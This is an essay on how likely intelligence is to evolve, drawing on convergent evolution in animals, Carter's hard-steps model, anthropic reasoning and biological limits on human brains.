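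Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor very roughly 600 million years ago. It was probably a small worm-like animal with, at most, a simple nervous system. Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells to use as shields. But many live for only a year or two, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch. The young have little chance to learn from their parents, so knowledge barely accumulates across generations.

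Elephants and whales are much closer relatives of humans. DNA estimates put their last common ancestors with us about 90 to 100 million years ago, and their large brains evolved separately from those of apes. Joshua Plotnik and colleagues gave pairs of Asian elephants a rope whose two ends had to be pulled at the same time to get food, and the elephants learned to wait for a partner before pulling. In an earlier test, one elephant out of three used a mirror to find a mark on her own head. Elephants have also failed at tasks that look easy. Moti Nissani trained some to take the lid off a bucket to get food, and he then placed the lid on the ground beside the open bucket. Many of them still tossed the lid away before reaching for the food, which suggests they had learned a routine without understanding what the lid did.

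The best experiments on whale intelligence are with bottlenose dolphins. In the 1980s Louis Herman and colleagues taught two dolphins artificial languages, one of gestures and one of sounds. The dolphins responded correctly when a change in word order reversed the meaning, such as whether to take the hoop to the ball or the ball to the hoop. They understood the sentences but did not use the languages to hold conversations. In the wild, humpback males learn songs from one another, and new songs spread across the South Pacific. The songs grow more complex for some years, but the whales then replace them with new, simpler ones, so the complexity does not keep building up.

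### The same circuit, built differently

Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of convergence if the animals inherited the brain circuits behind it from a common ancestor. Biologists disagreed for decades about whether birds and mammals did. Mammals reason with the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons at the surface of the brain. Birds have nothing that looks like it, but in 1969 Harvey Karten argued that a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge contains matching circuits with the same origin. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo's brain, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

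In February 2025 *Science* published three papers that bear on the dispute. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, neurons that receive sensory information pass it to integrating neurons, which pass it to output neurons. To find out when each kind of neuron forms, the team injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks cells as they copy their DNA. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, while in the mouse other neurons form before them. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryo. If birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor, its parts should form in the same places and in a similar order, so these differences suggest that it evolved separately in each group.

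In the second paper, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues mapped the cell types in the bird brain. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, the main result was that birds have kept most of the signal-damping inhibitory neurons found in other vertebrates, but their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have evolved differently. In the third, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues found that humans, mice and chickens share some stretches of DNA that help control how these brain regions develop.

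Together the papers are good evidence that birds and mammals evolved their advanced circuits separately, though from some of the same parts. Experts still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right in the older argument. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's ideas, and Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on the first two papers, said that both men were right. Tosches also thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent brain from vertebrate parts. That would make convergence more likely among vertebrates, but not in a replay of evolution that produced no vertebrates.

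### Cumulative culture as a bottleneck

The philosopher Russell Powell takes a position between Gould and Conway Morris in his book *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He argues that complex minds evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects and spiders, and in cephalopods such as octopuses, so a replay of evolution would probably produce them too. But he thinks cumulative culture may have depended on an unusual combination of circumstances. Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone, and only humans have it on a large scale.

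Learners have to copy a complicated technique very accurately for it to last. Suppose a technique has 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and each expert teaches five learners, who copy each step correctly with probability *p*. Each expert then trains an average of 5 × *p*^20 new experts. If *p* is 0.99, that is about 4.1, and the technique spreads. If *p* is 0.90, it is about 0.6, and the technique dies out. Real learners can correct some mistakes through practice, so the threshold is less sharp, but a species could be fairly good at copying and still keep only simple techniques.

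Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1996 that evolution has trouble producing the accurate copying that complicated traditions require. Accurate copying gives an individual a net benefit only where there are complicated traditions to copy, and such traditions build up only once many individuals copy accurately. The first good copier in a population therefore gains little, however useful the ability would be if everyone had it. This could explain why many animals learn from one another while only humans have science, but it doesn't explain how human ancestors overcame the difficulty.

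Experiments in 2024 suggest that the gap is narrower than it looked. Alice Bridges and colleagues trained bumblebees to open a two-step puzzle box, which no untrained bee had managed in up to 24 days, and some bees learned it by watching the trained ones. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues found that chimpanzees in Zambia could also learn from others a skill that none had discovered in three months. In both cases, though, people had taught the first animal, and the learners did not improve the technique. Cumulative culture may need several ordinary abilities together rather than one that only humans have. Powell's view seems the best supported of the three, but his claim about culture rests mainly on a single case.

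### What convergence can't rule out

Intelligence in crows is better evidence than human intelligence about whether intelligence would evolve again, because people would still be here to observe crows if crows had not become intelligent. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have pointed out that convergent evolution avoids this observation selection bias only partly, because the shared ancestor may already have had the improbable features that intelligence needed.

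If a brain capable of becoming intelligent arose on only one planet in a million, but several of its descendants then usually became clever, observers would live only on those rare planets. They would see clever birds and mammals and conclude that cleverness evolves easily. That would be true only once the shared ancestor of birds and mammals existed. Reaching that ancestor could have taken a hard step, a necessary change that usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable, and observers could not tell this from the birds.

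Comparing humans with another intelligent species can only test evolution since their last common ancestor. That covers roughly the last 100 million years for elephants and whales, and about 600 million for octopuses. Octopuses are therefore the most valuable case, but the ancestor they share with humans already had complex cells and probably neurons. No comparison between animals can show how likely life, complex cells or the first animals were to arise.

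Crows, octopuses, elephants and whales show that several lineages can evolve some of the mental abilities humans have. None of them reached human-level intelligence, so humans are the only example, and one example is also too few to judge how often lineages of clever animals get that far.

### Did humans get in first?

Human-level intelligence may have evolved only once because the first species to reach it stopped others from doing so. This pre-emption reply weakens Mayr's argument that eyes evolved many times and high intelligence only once. An animal with eyes does not prevent others from evolving them, but a species with weapons and farms might well prevent others from taking up its way of life. Sagan made a brief version of this point about civilisations in his exchange with Mayr, saying that Europeans destroyed Aztec civilisation before anyone could learn whether it would have built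 radio telescopes. A slightly more capable species might likewise eliminate rivals that would have reached human-level intelligence later.

The fate of the other hominins fits this reasonably well. Around 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the Earth with Neanderthals, Denisovans and several other human species. By about 40,000 years ago, most or all of them had gone. Neanderthals used fire and made glue from birch bark, but they disappeared within several thousand years of the main arrival of modern humans in Europe. Researchers still argue over how much of this was due to competition rather than small populations, a changing climate or interbreeding. Interbreeding left most people outside Africa with about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

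Neanderthals would not count as a second origin of human-level intelligence even if they had survived and built cities. They and modern humans inherited their hands, upright posture, stone tools and already large brains from a common ancestor that lived within roughly the last 700,000 years.

Hominins that lived out of reach of *Homo sapiens* are a better test. *Homo erectus* lived on Java for over a million years, and hominins were making stone tools on the island of Flores about a million years ago. Modern humans arrived in the region long afterwards, so they could not have held these populations back, yet neither developed anything like modern technology. These were small, local populations that might have needed more time, but they show that hands, tools and even a hominin brain don't quickly lead to science.

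Pre-emption also can't explain why no species reached human-level intelligence before humans did. Animals with brains have existed for over 500 million years, and *Homo sapiens* for less than 0.1% of that time. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver treats isolated continents as natural experiments. Australia and South America had their own mammals for tens of millions of years before people came, and neither produced a technological species. South America even had monkeys for most of that time.

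If the first technological species always shuts out the others, every planet with such a species will have just one, whether intelligence evolves easily or not. The absence of rivals to humans today therefore reveals little about how easily intelligence evolves. It is harder to explain why no technological species appeared in the hundreds of millions of years before humans, when there was none to shut others out.

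### If humans vanished

If humans disappeared, they would no longer keep another species from evolving similar intelligence. Evolution could start from the capable brains of apes, monkeys, elephants and crows, if those animals survived whatever removed humans. The great apes might not, since all of them are already endangered.

Evolution would have a good deal of time, though less than the five billion years that Sagan gave the Earth. The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years, and estimates of how long plants can survive range from several hundred million years to over 1.5 billion. Even 500 million years is more than seven times the 66 million years it took small mammals to give rise to people after the dinosaurs died out. Human ancestors went from an ape's brain to a modern one in only about seven million years. These comparisons show only that there is enough time for human-level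 intelligence to evolve again.

The body may matter as much as the brain. Humans had hands that could make things and lived on land, where they could use fire to cook, and later to bake pottery and smelt metal. Dolphins have no hands, and octopuses have excellent arms but can't light a fire under water. Crows can make tools but could hardly use heavy ones. Elephants live on land and have a strong, delicate trunk, but they usually have one calf every four or five years, so their populations recover slowly and selection acts over fewer generations. Monkeys are probably the most obvious candidates. Capuchins in Brazil have been cracking food with stones for about 3,000 years, but their methods have changed only slightly.

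Sagan would have objected that this list describes the human route, which may not be the only one. Perhaps an underwater species could find a source of concentrated energy other than fire, but nobody has worked out in detail how it would get from there to metals and electronics. A later species might find industry harder to start because humans have used much of the easily mined coal, which takes many millions of years to form. But it might get some metal from human ruins if it appeared before they rusted away or sank into the ground.

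The greatest uncertainty is whether any of these animals would develop cumulative culture. Only one lineage is known to have done it, and biologists disagree about what made it possible. Any estimate of the probability that it would happen again is a guess.

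## What does the date of our arrival show?

Comparisons between living animals can't show how likely life or complex cells were to arise, because every animal inherited both. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to judge how likely the whole sequence from the origin of life to intelligence was, using only the fact that humans appeared late in the period when the Earth can support life. He concluded that evolution usually takes far longer to produce intelligence than a planet stays habitable, so intelligent life must be rare. His conclusion assumes that the Earth was ready for intelligent life long before humans appeared, and that the existence of humans isn't itself evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Both assumptions are disputed.

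### Carter's argument

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, describe how Carter compared three lengths of time. The Earth was about 5 billion years old, in round figures, when intelligent observers appeared on it. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all, which Carter took as the limit for life on Earth. The third length is unknown. It is the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like the Earth if the planet lasted forever. His argument runs roughly as follows:

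1. The pace of evolution depends on biology and the lifetime of the Sun depends on physics, so the unknown average could be shorter or longer than the Sun's lifetime by many powers of ten.
2. It would be a coincidence if the two were about the same.
3. If the average were much shorter, observers would usually appear while their planet was young, and humans did not.
4. The average is therefore probably much longer than the Sun's lifetime, and most planets like the Earth never produce observers.
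5. The few that do must produce them before their star makes life impossible, so humans would find that they had arrived in time however unlikely this was.

The second step is reasonable if biologists have no idea of the average. If the average were equally likely to fall in any of twenty powers of ten, it would have only a 5% chance of falling in the same one as the Sun's lifetime. The third step is easier to attack. Carter defended it by saying it was "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay, but geologists have since suggested several.

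The Earth will also stay habitable for less time than Carter first thought. Later models suggest that land plants, at least, will die out in about 1 to 1.9 billion years, from heat or a lack of carbon dioxide. If so, humans arrived 70 to 80% of the way through the habitable period rather than halfway.

### Five locks in an hour

Carter supposed that most of the steps leading to intelligence were easy and a few were hard. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he illustrates the difference with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy in several hundred throws but hard in a dozen, because the average wait is 42 throws and the chance of success within twelve is about 24%.

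The economist Robin Hanson compared hard steps to locks in *The Great Filter* (1998), an essay about why space looks lifeless. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. Each lock has one more dial than the one before, so it takes ten times as long to open on average. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The LessWrong article *great filter* quotes Hanson's average times for the successful attempts, converted here from hours.

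| Lock | Average time with no deadline | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

About 14 minutes are left at the end, roughly the time that each of the two hardest locks took. Someone who heard only about successes could identify the two easy locks but could not tell the ten-hour lock from the hundred-hour one. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note that even a lock with an average time of a million years would take about as long in the successful attempts.

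Humans were bound to find themselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, since planets where it didn't have nobody to observe them. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), Hanson concluded that the early appearance of life on Earth does not show that life starts easily. The origin of life could have been a very hard step that happened early here because the other steps toward intelligence also needed time.

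### How many hard steps?

The leftover time contains information about the number of hard steps. Suppose a step has a constant small chance λ of happening each year. If it is hard, the chance that it has happened by time *t* is about λ*t*. For *n* hard steps that must happen in a fixed order, the chance that all of them are complete by time *t* is about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × *t*ⁿ / *n*!

The *n*! is there because only one of the possible orders counts. Now suppose that all the steps are complete by the end of the habitable period, *T*. To find the chance that they were already complete after a fraction *f* of it, divide the expression at time *fT* by its value at time *T*. The rates and the *n*! cancel, which leaves

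(*fT*)ⁿ / *T*ⁿ = *f*ⁿ

Given success, the dates of the steps are distributed like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the expected time left after the last step is *T*/(*n* + 1).

Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation by Hanson in which the Earth has 1.1 billion years left. 4.5 billion of its 5.6 billion years have passed, so *f* is about 0.80. If there were seven hard steps, the chance of finishing as early as humans did is 0.80 to the seventh power, or about 21%, and the expected time left is 0.7 billion years. With three hard steps, the chance is 52% and the expected time left is 1.4 billion years. With twenty, the chance is only about 1%. Four steps give an expected time closest to 1.1 billion years, but anything from one to about a dozen steps is believable.

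Carter raised his estimate of the number of hard steps as the Earth's expected future shrank. He first proposed one or two. In 2007 he thought there were between four and eight, most likely five if all of them happened on Earth, or six if life began on Mars and was carried here.

The formula also implies that becoming human could have been one hard step, but probably not several. If the appearance of humans was the last of seven hard steps, the other six should be scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%.

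Some people see the spacing of past events as further support, but it is weak evidence. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between them at 0.84 billion years, close to the average of about 0.93 billion years expected for five hard steps in 5.6 billion years. The longest gap is only two or three times the shortest, but random gaps vary so much that a far less even spacing would also have fitted.

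The rates cancel out of the formula, so the date of human arrival can't show how hard the steps were. The formula also can't show that the steps existed, because it assumes them.

### Estimating the odds from the fossil record

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) took a list of transitions as given and estimated how hard they were. In their four-step calculation, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion and human intelligence roughly now. They assumed that each transition had a constant chance of happening once the previous one had happened.

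The calculation is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability for each possible average waiting time (the prior) and revises those probabilities using the observed dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave each tenfold range of waiting times the same prior probability, from a few minutes (roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide) to 10 billion billion years. They corrected for the selection effect by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions would happen before the Earth became uninhabitable.

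The table gives the probability that a planet like the Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time.

| Transitions included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (life, intelligence) | 42% | 2.6% |
| 3 (adding complex cells) | 27% | 0.2% |
| 4 (adding sex) | 18% | 0.03% |

The probabilities fall because the dates are strong evidence against short average waiting times but almost no evidence against long ones. A transition that took a billion years is very unlikely to have an average waiting time of 100 million years. But an average of a trillion years fits the dates about as well as an average of a trillion trillion, because only planets where the transition happened in time have anyone to do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare, and that humans may be alone in the observable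 universe if intelligence elsewhere needs similar transitions.

They acknowledge that their estimate of how rare intelligence is depends on the prior. If the prior ruled out average times above 40 billion years for each of three transitions, there would be a 10% probability that a planet like the Earth has a better than one-in-ten chance of producing intelligence. They consider this limit unrealistically low, because a transition that needs many unlikely changes at once could take almost any length of time. That is a fair argument for the origin of life, which nobody has explained in detail, but it is less convincing for the later growth of intelligence, since crows and octopuses independently evolved some of the same abilities.

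### Was the Earth ready any earlier?

Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. They argue that each major change was likely once conditions on Earth allowed it, and that humans arrived late because those conditions took billions of years to develop.

Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. It then probably held 1 to 10% of today's level for a long time, though some estimates are lower. Oxygen settled near today's level only about 420 to 400 million years ago. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live somewhere long-term, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and open fires need about 88% of it. The air has therefore been reliably fit for humans for only the last 9% of Earth's history.

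This makes a large difference to Carter's argument. If Earth became habitable for humans 400 million years ago and will remain so for another billion years, humans appeared less than a third of the way through that period. Three hard steps within it would have had only about a 2% chance of being completed so early. Our late arrival would then give no reason to believe that any hard steps occurred after the air became breathable, although some could have occurred before.

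Oxygen explains the earlier changes less well. Complex cells needed very little of it, and there may have been enough for hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. Geologists disagree about whether a shortage held back the first animals. Life and photosynthesis both began without oxygen in the air, so something else must have determined when they started. Mills and colleagues suggest that life had to wait for oceans to form and sterilizing meteorite impacts to end, and that photosynthesis may have had to wait for cooler seas or for more land and fresh water.

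They also question whether changes that seem to have happened only once were really improbable, since other lineages may have made the same change and died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

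Another possibility is pre-emption, in which the first arrival prevents later ones. This may also explain why no second species has human-level intelligence. A successful newcomer can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. For example, life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to begin, and living things later added oxygen to it.

These are good reasons not to treat uniqueness as proof of improbability, but they don't show that the changes were probable. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that they have not refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been predictable. They argue that it was only a matter of time once photosynthesis evolved, but if it depended on luck, it would be a geological hard step. Part of Carter's coincidence also remains, because the Earth's chemistry would have to change on about the same timescale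 as the Sun.

Two earlier papers already contain answers to the point about oxygen. In 2007 Carter considered two possibilities. If outside causes delayed the oxygen, the habitable period is shorter and his original estimate of one or two hard steps applies again. He thought it more plausible that living things raised the oxygen level after one of the hard steps, in which case the delay is part of what his model explains.

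Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the idea by assuming that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was high enough, which they put at 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made short waiting times more probable, but over 60% of the probability still went to waiting times so long that intelligence would have less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. Much of that comes from the prior, which in their ordinary two-step calculation put about a third of the probability on such long waiting times before they used any dates. Their better argument is that a rival model has to explain every long delay, including the one before complex cells. Mills and colleagues have a good explanation for the delay before humans but only tentative ones for the other delays.

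### Evidence that could decide

Telescopes that analyse the atmospheres of distant planets could help settle the matter. If the origin of life is a hard step, few Earth-like planets will have gases that living things produce. If life starts easily but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is hard to evolve, many planets will resemble the early Earth and few will have much oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen will be common on the older planets. These observations would not show whether animals or intelligence are hard to evolve. To test that, Mills and colleagues propose looking for signs of technology, but finding none would mean little at present because astronomers have searched so little of the sky.

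Red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up about three-quarters of all ordinary stars, provide another test of the hard-steps model. They last around a hundred times as long as the Sun. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available, so with three very hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable a hundred times as long would be a million times as likely to produce intelligence. Nearly all observers should then live near red dwarfs, unless the planets there are much less suitable for complex life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that these planets are at least 10,000 times less suitable than the Earth. Finding that they are just as suitable would count heavily against the model.

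Finding a second, unrelated form of life nearby would show that the origin of life is not astronomically improbable. So would evidence that life began within about five million years of the Earth becoming habitable. Better dates for past conditions would test the alternative, that the environment caused the delay, because the environment can't explain a delay that continued long after conditions became suitable.

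### Is our existence evidence?

In his argument, Carter gives no weight to the mere fact that humans exist. Whether that is correct depends on how people should reason about their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, each in a separate numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Everyone knows the set-up, but nobody can see anyone else.

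According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Everyone in the example wakes up in a room whichever way the coin lands, so waking up in one is no evidence about the toss, and the probability of tails stays at 50%. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers would exist if they were true. A hundred times as many people exist if the coin lands tails, so the probability of tails rises to about 99%.

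Now suppose someone learns their room is one of the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails. Someone who uses only self-sampling moves from 50% to about 99% confidence in heads. Someone who also accepts self-indication moves from 99% confidence in tails back to 50%.

The same disagreement arises about intelligence. Under self-sampling, humans are equally likely to exist whether intelligence is rare or common, and our late arrival is evidence against intelligence evolving quickly and easily. Under self-indication, the existence of humans is strong evidence that intelligence is common. If one theory implies ten civilisations like ours and another implies ten billion, self-indication multiplies the odds of the second over the first by a billion. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added this assumption to their model, it no longer produced extremely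 long waiting times.

The self-indication assumption doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, however. If intelligence usually appeared within 100 million years, few observers would find themselves the first to evolve on a planet 4.5 billion years old. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the assumption may favour an intermediate difficulty, in which intelligence takes several billion years but evolves fairly reliably. A slow rise in oxygen would produce this pattern.

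The main objection to self-indication is that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one, without any astronomical evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues understandably set the assumption aside, partly for this reason.

But self-sampling also has a problem, because the answer can depend on who belongs to the reference class. If the class includes only people in the first ten rooms, learning the room number changes nothing. Carter's third step has the same problem, since it compares humans with observers on younger planets. Someone who counted only observers on planets as old as the Earth would have no reason to be surprised that humans arrived late.

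## Is the human brain near a biological limit?

However long evolution took to produce a technological species, the first one only had to reason well enough to develop science and technology. Human ability may therefore be closer to that minimum than to the maximum biology allows. The case for this is fairly strong, because people differ widely in ability despite having much the same bodies, and because some of the limits on brains come from the way human ancestors lived. How much better a biological brain could be is far less certain.

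### The first species to qualify

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks they filled this niche because they got there first, not because they were well adapted to it. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. A species needs some minimum level of ability to start a technological civilisation.
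2. Evolution raised ability in the human lineage gradually.
3. Once people had passed the minimum, knowledge accumulated much faster than genes could change.
4. Civilisation therefore appeared before evolution had raised ability far above the minimum.

A slowly filling bath overflows in the same way, when the water is barely above the rim.

The third step is easy to support for recent history. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) calculate that a mutation raising fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 28 years a generation, that is about 260,000 years, whereas people went from the first farms to nuclear weapons in about 10,000 years.

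The long delay before farming is a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument. If the first *Homo sapiens* already had the necessary ability, evolution had 300,000 years, or some 10,000 generations, to add to it. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 studies of fossil skulls and found that brain size grew steadily from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Farming then began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, among peoples whose ancestors had separated tens of thousands of years earlier. The simplest explanation is that those ancestors already had the ability to farm but the climate prevented it.

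People may therefore be somewhat above the minimum, though probably not far. At its average rate over seven million years, hominin brain volume would have grown by only about 50 ml in 300,000 years, half a standard deviation or less among people. This is only a rough guide, because growth was faster than average during those 300,000 years and volume is a poor measure of ability.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that humans are near the minimum, and the maximum could be just above it. Finding out requires looking at what stops brains from getting better.

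### What holds a brain back

The best-known constraint is energy, since a large brain leaves less for the rest of the body. Bostrom and his co-authors note that a newborn's brain uses about 60% of the baby's total energy. Human ancestors were limited by how much food they could find, not by the minimum energy that physics requires for processing information. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough for nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on roughly one signal a second. Even if every signal required a thousand erasures, the brain would be using thousands of times the minimum energy.

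Birth limits the size of a baby's head because walking upright requires a fairly narrow pelvis. This limit is an accident of ancestry. A kangaroo is born tiny and does most of its growing in a pouch, so its mother's pelvis doesn't limit the size of its brain. Human brains could also do more of their growing after birth, but a longer childhood was dangerous for hunter-gatherers. Caesarean sections and safer childhoods have relaxed both limits.

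Wiring is a more basic problem. If each neuron linked to a fixed fraction of the others, a brain with ten times as many neurons would need a hundred times as many links. Large brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to a smaller fraction of the rest, but the wiring still takes up a growing share of the space. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species in 2000 and found that when the volume of grey matter doubles, that of white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres, increases by a factor of about 2.3.

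Signals also take longer to cross longer connections. A neuron sends a signal by letting charged atoms through its membrane, one stretch after another, which is far slower than sending a pulse of light or electric current. Fatty insulation and thicker fibres can speed up the signal, but doubling the speed of an insulated fibre requires roughly twice the diameter and four times the cross-sectional area.

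| | Neurons | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Signals or cycles per second | About 1 on average in the cortex, a few hundred at peak | Several billion |
| Speed of transmission | About 1 m/s in thin fibres, up to 120 m/s in the thickest nerves | About 200 million m/s in optical fibre |
| Time to cross 15 cm | From about 1 to 150 milliseconds | Less than a millionth of a millisecond |

These figures compare speed, not intelligence. A neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires, and a computer needs many cycles to imitate that. But slow neurons limit how many steps a brain can take one after another. If each step takes about five milliseconds, a person who recognises a face in half a second has used at most a hundred steps in a row, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel.

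Blood also has to carry away the heat that neurons produce. If the same brain cells worked ten times as hard, they would produce about 200 watts of heat inside the skull. Brain tissue suffers damage a few degrees above normal body temperature, whereas computer chips commonly run at 80°C.

Any thinking system has to trade off size, speed and energy, because signals take time to travel and computation produces heat. The brain's slow signals and delicate proteins come from very old ancestors that humans share with other animals. Physics doesn't require them, but no amount of breeding is likely to remove them. The limits set by a narrow pelvis and a scarce food supply are more recent and easier to get around.

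Variation among people is the best evidence that humans are not at a biological limit. About one person in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above the average on an IQ test, and these people eat an ordinary diet and most were born vaginally. IQ scores only rank people, so they don't show how much better this group reasons. Still, a population whose average matched theirs would be far better at mathematics and science than the present one, and no known physical law rules it out.

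### If it would help, why don't we have it?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test, the evolutionary optimality challenge, for any supposed improvement to the human body or mind. If the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? Evolution has produced brains that no engineer can match, so anyone proposing an easy improvement should suspect a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer.

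One possible reason evolution has not already produced a better brain is that circumstances have changed. A person who could ignore everything except a page of text would do well in an office but would have been easy prey on the savannah, where people needed to notice movement at the edge of vision. More brain growth in the womb would once have required food that mothers could not spare, but many people today would happily eat more in return for a better brain. This explanation helps only when we know what the trade-off was. Stimulants such as modafinil keep people awake, but sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands its other functions, so Bostrom and his co-authors advise caution about cutting down on it.

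Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. It could hardly have put silicon chips in the brain, even if they would have been useful. It also cannot plan ahead, so it may miss an improvement that requires several mutations if each is harmful without the others. Every child has several dozen new mutations, some slightly harmful, and selection takes many generations to remove the harmful ones. A brain without them might work better than any that has ever existed.

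The remaining possibility is that people want traits that natural selection does not favor. They may value mathematical talent or a good memory out of proportion to its effect on how many children they have. Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies people with higher IQs have fewer children, which might be an example. But a trait that lowers fitness may also be unpleasant to have. Mice engineered to have better memories, for example, were also more sensitive to pain.

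Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge assumes evolution makes organisms nearly perfect. Bostrom and his co-authors reply, fairly, that overrating evolution would only make the challenge too strict, so a proposal that meets it is stronger than it seems. The challenge is a good reason to distrust a pill that is supposed to make everyone cleverer without any drawbacks, but it is not a reason to think that human brains are as good as they can be.

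### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Bostrom's argument requires only that genes change slowly compared with culture, and ancient DNA shows that they have kept changing. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, together with 6,438 modern people. The main difficulty was migration. When herders from the steppe moved into Europe, their genetic variants became more common there whether or not those variants helped anyone survive. The team used each person's genetic similarity to all the others to predict how common a variant should be, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction.

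They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly favoured one variant over another. They also calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants on a trait, as measured in people living today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for intelligence rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, and the scores have hardly changed since. Modern science therefore arose without any visible genetic rise to explain it, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument.

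The result for schooling holds up fairly well. It appeared again when the team used effects measured in East Asians, whose population history could not have produced the same errors. Comparisons within families also supported it, though more weakly.

It is much less clear what selection was favouring. For most of that time nobody in the region could read, and intelligence tests did not exist. The variants that raise the scores for schooling and intelligence overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism instead. Akbari and his co-authors warn against reading the results as selection for the modern traits themselves.

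The scores are also weak predictors. If a score explains 5% of the variance in intelligence among people today, its correlation with intelligence is about 0.22. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score then predicts a rise of only about 0.16 standard deviations in intelligence, or 2.5 IQ points in ten thousand years. The real genetic change could have been larger, because the score misses many variants, or zero, because the same variants may have had different effects in Bronze Age conditions.

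In Iceland, the recent trend has gone the other way. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated polygenic scores for schooling for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had their first child about seven months later and had 0.084 fewer children on average. The effect in men was weaker. Nearly all of the difference came from children born to very young parents, and the link between score and number of children disappeared when the researchers excluded births to women under 22. Most of the effect remained among women with the same amount of education, so longer schooling does not fully explain it.

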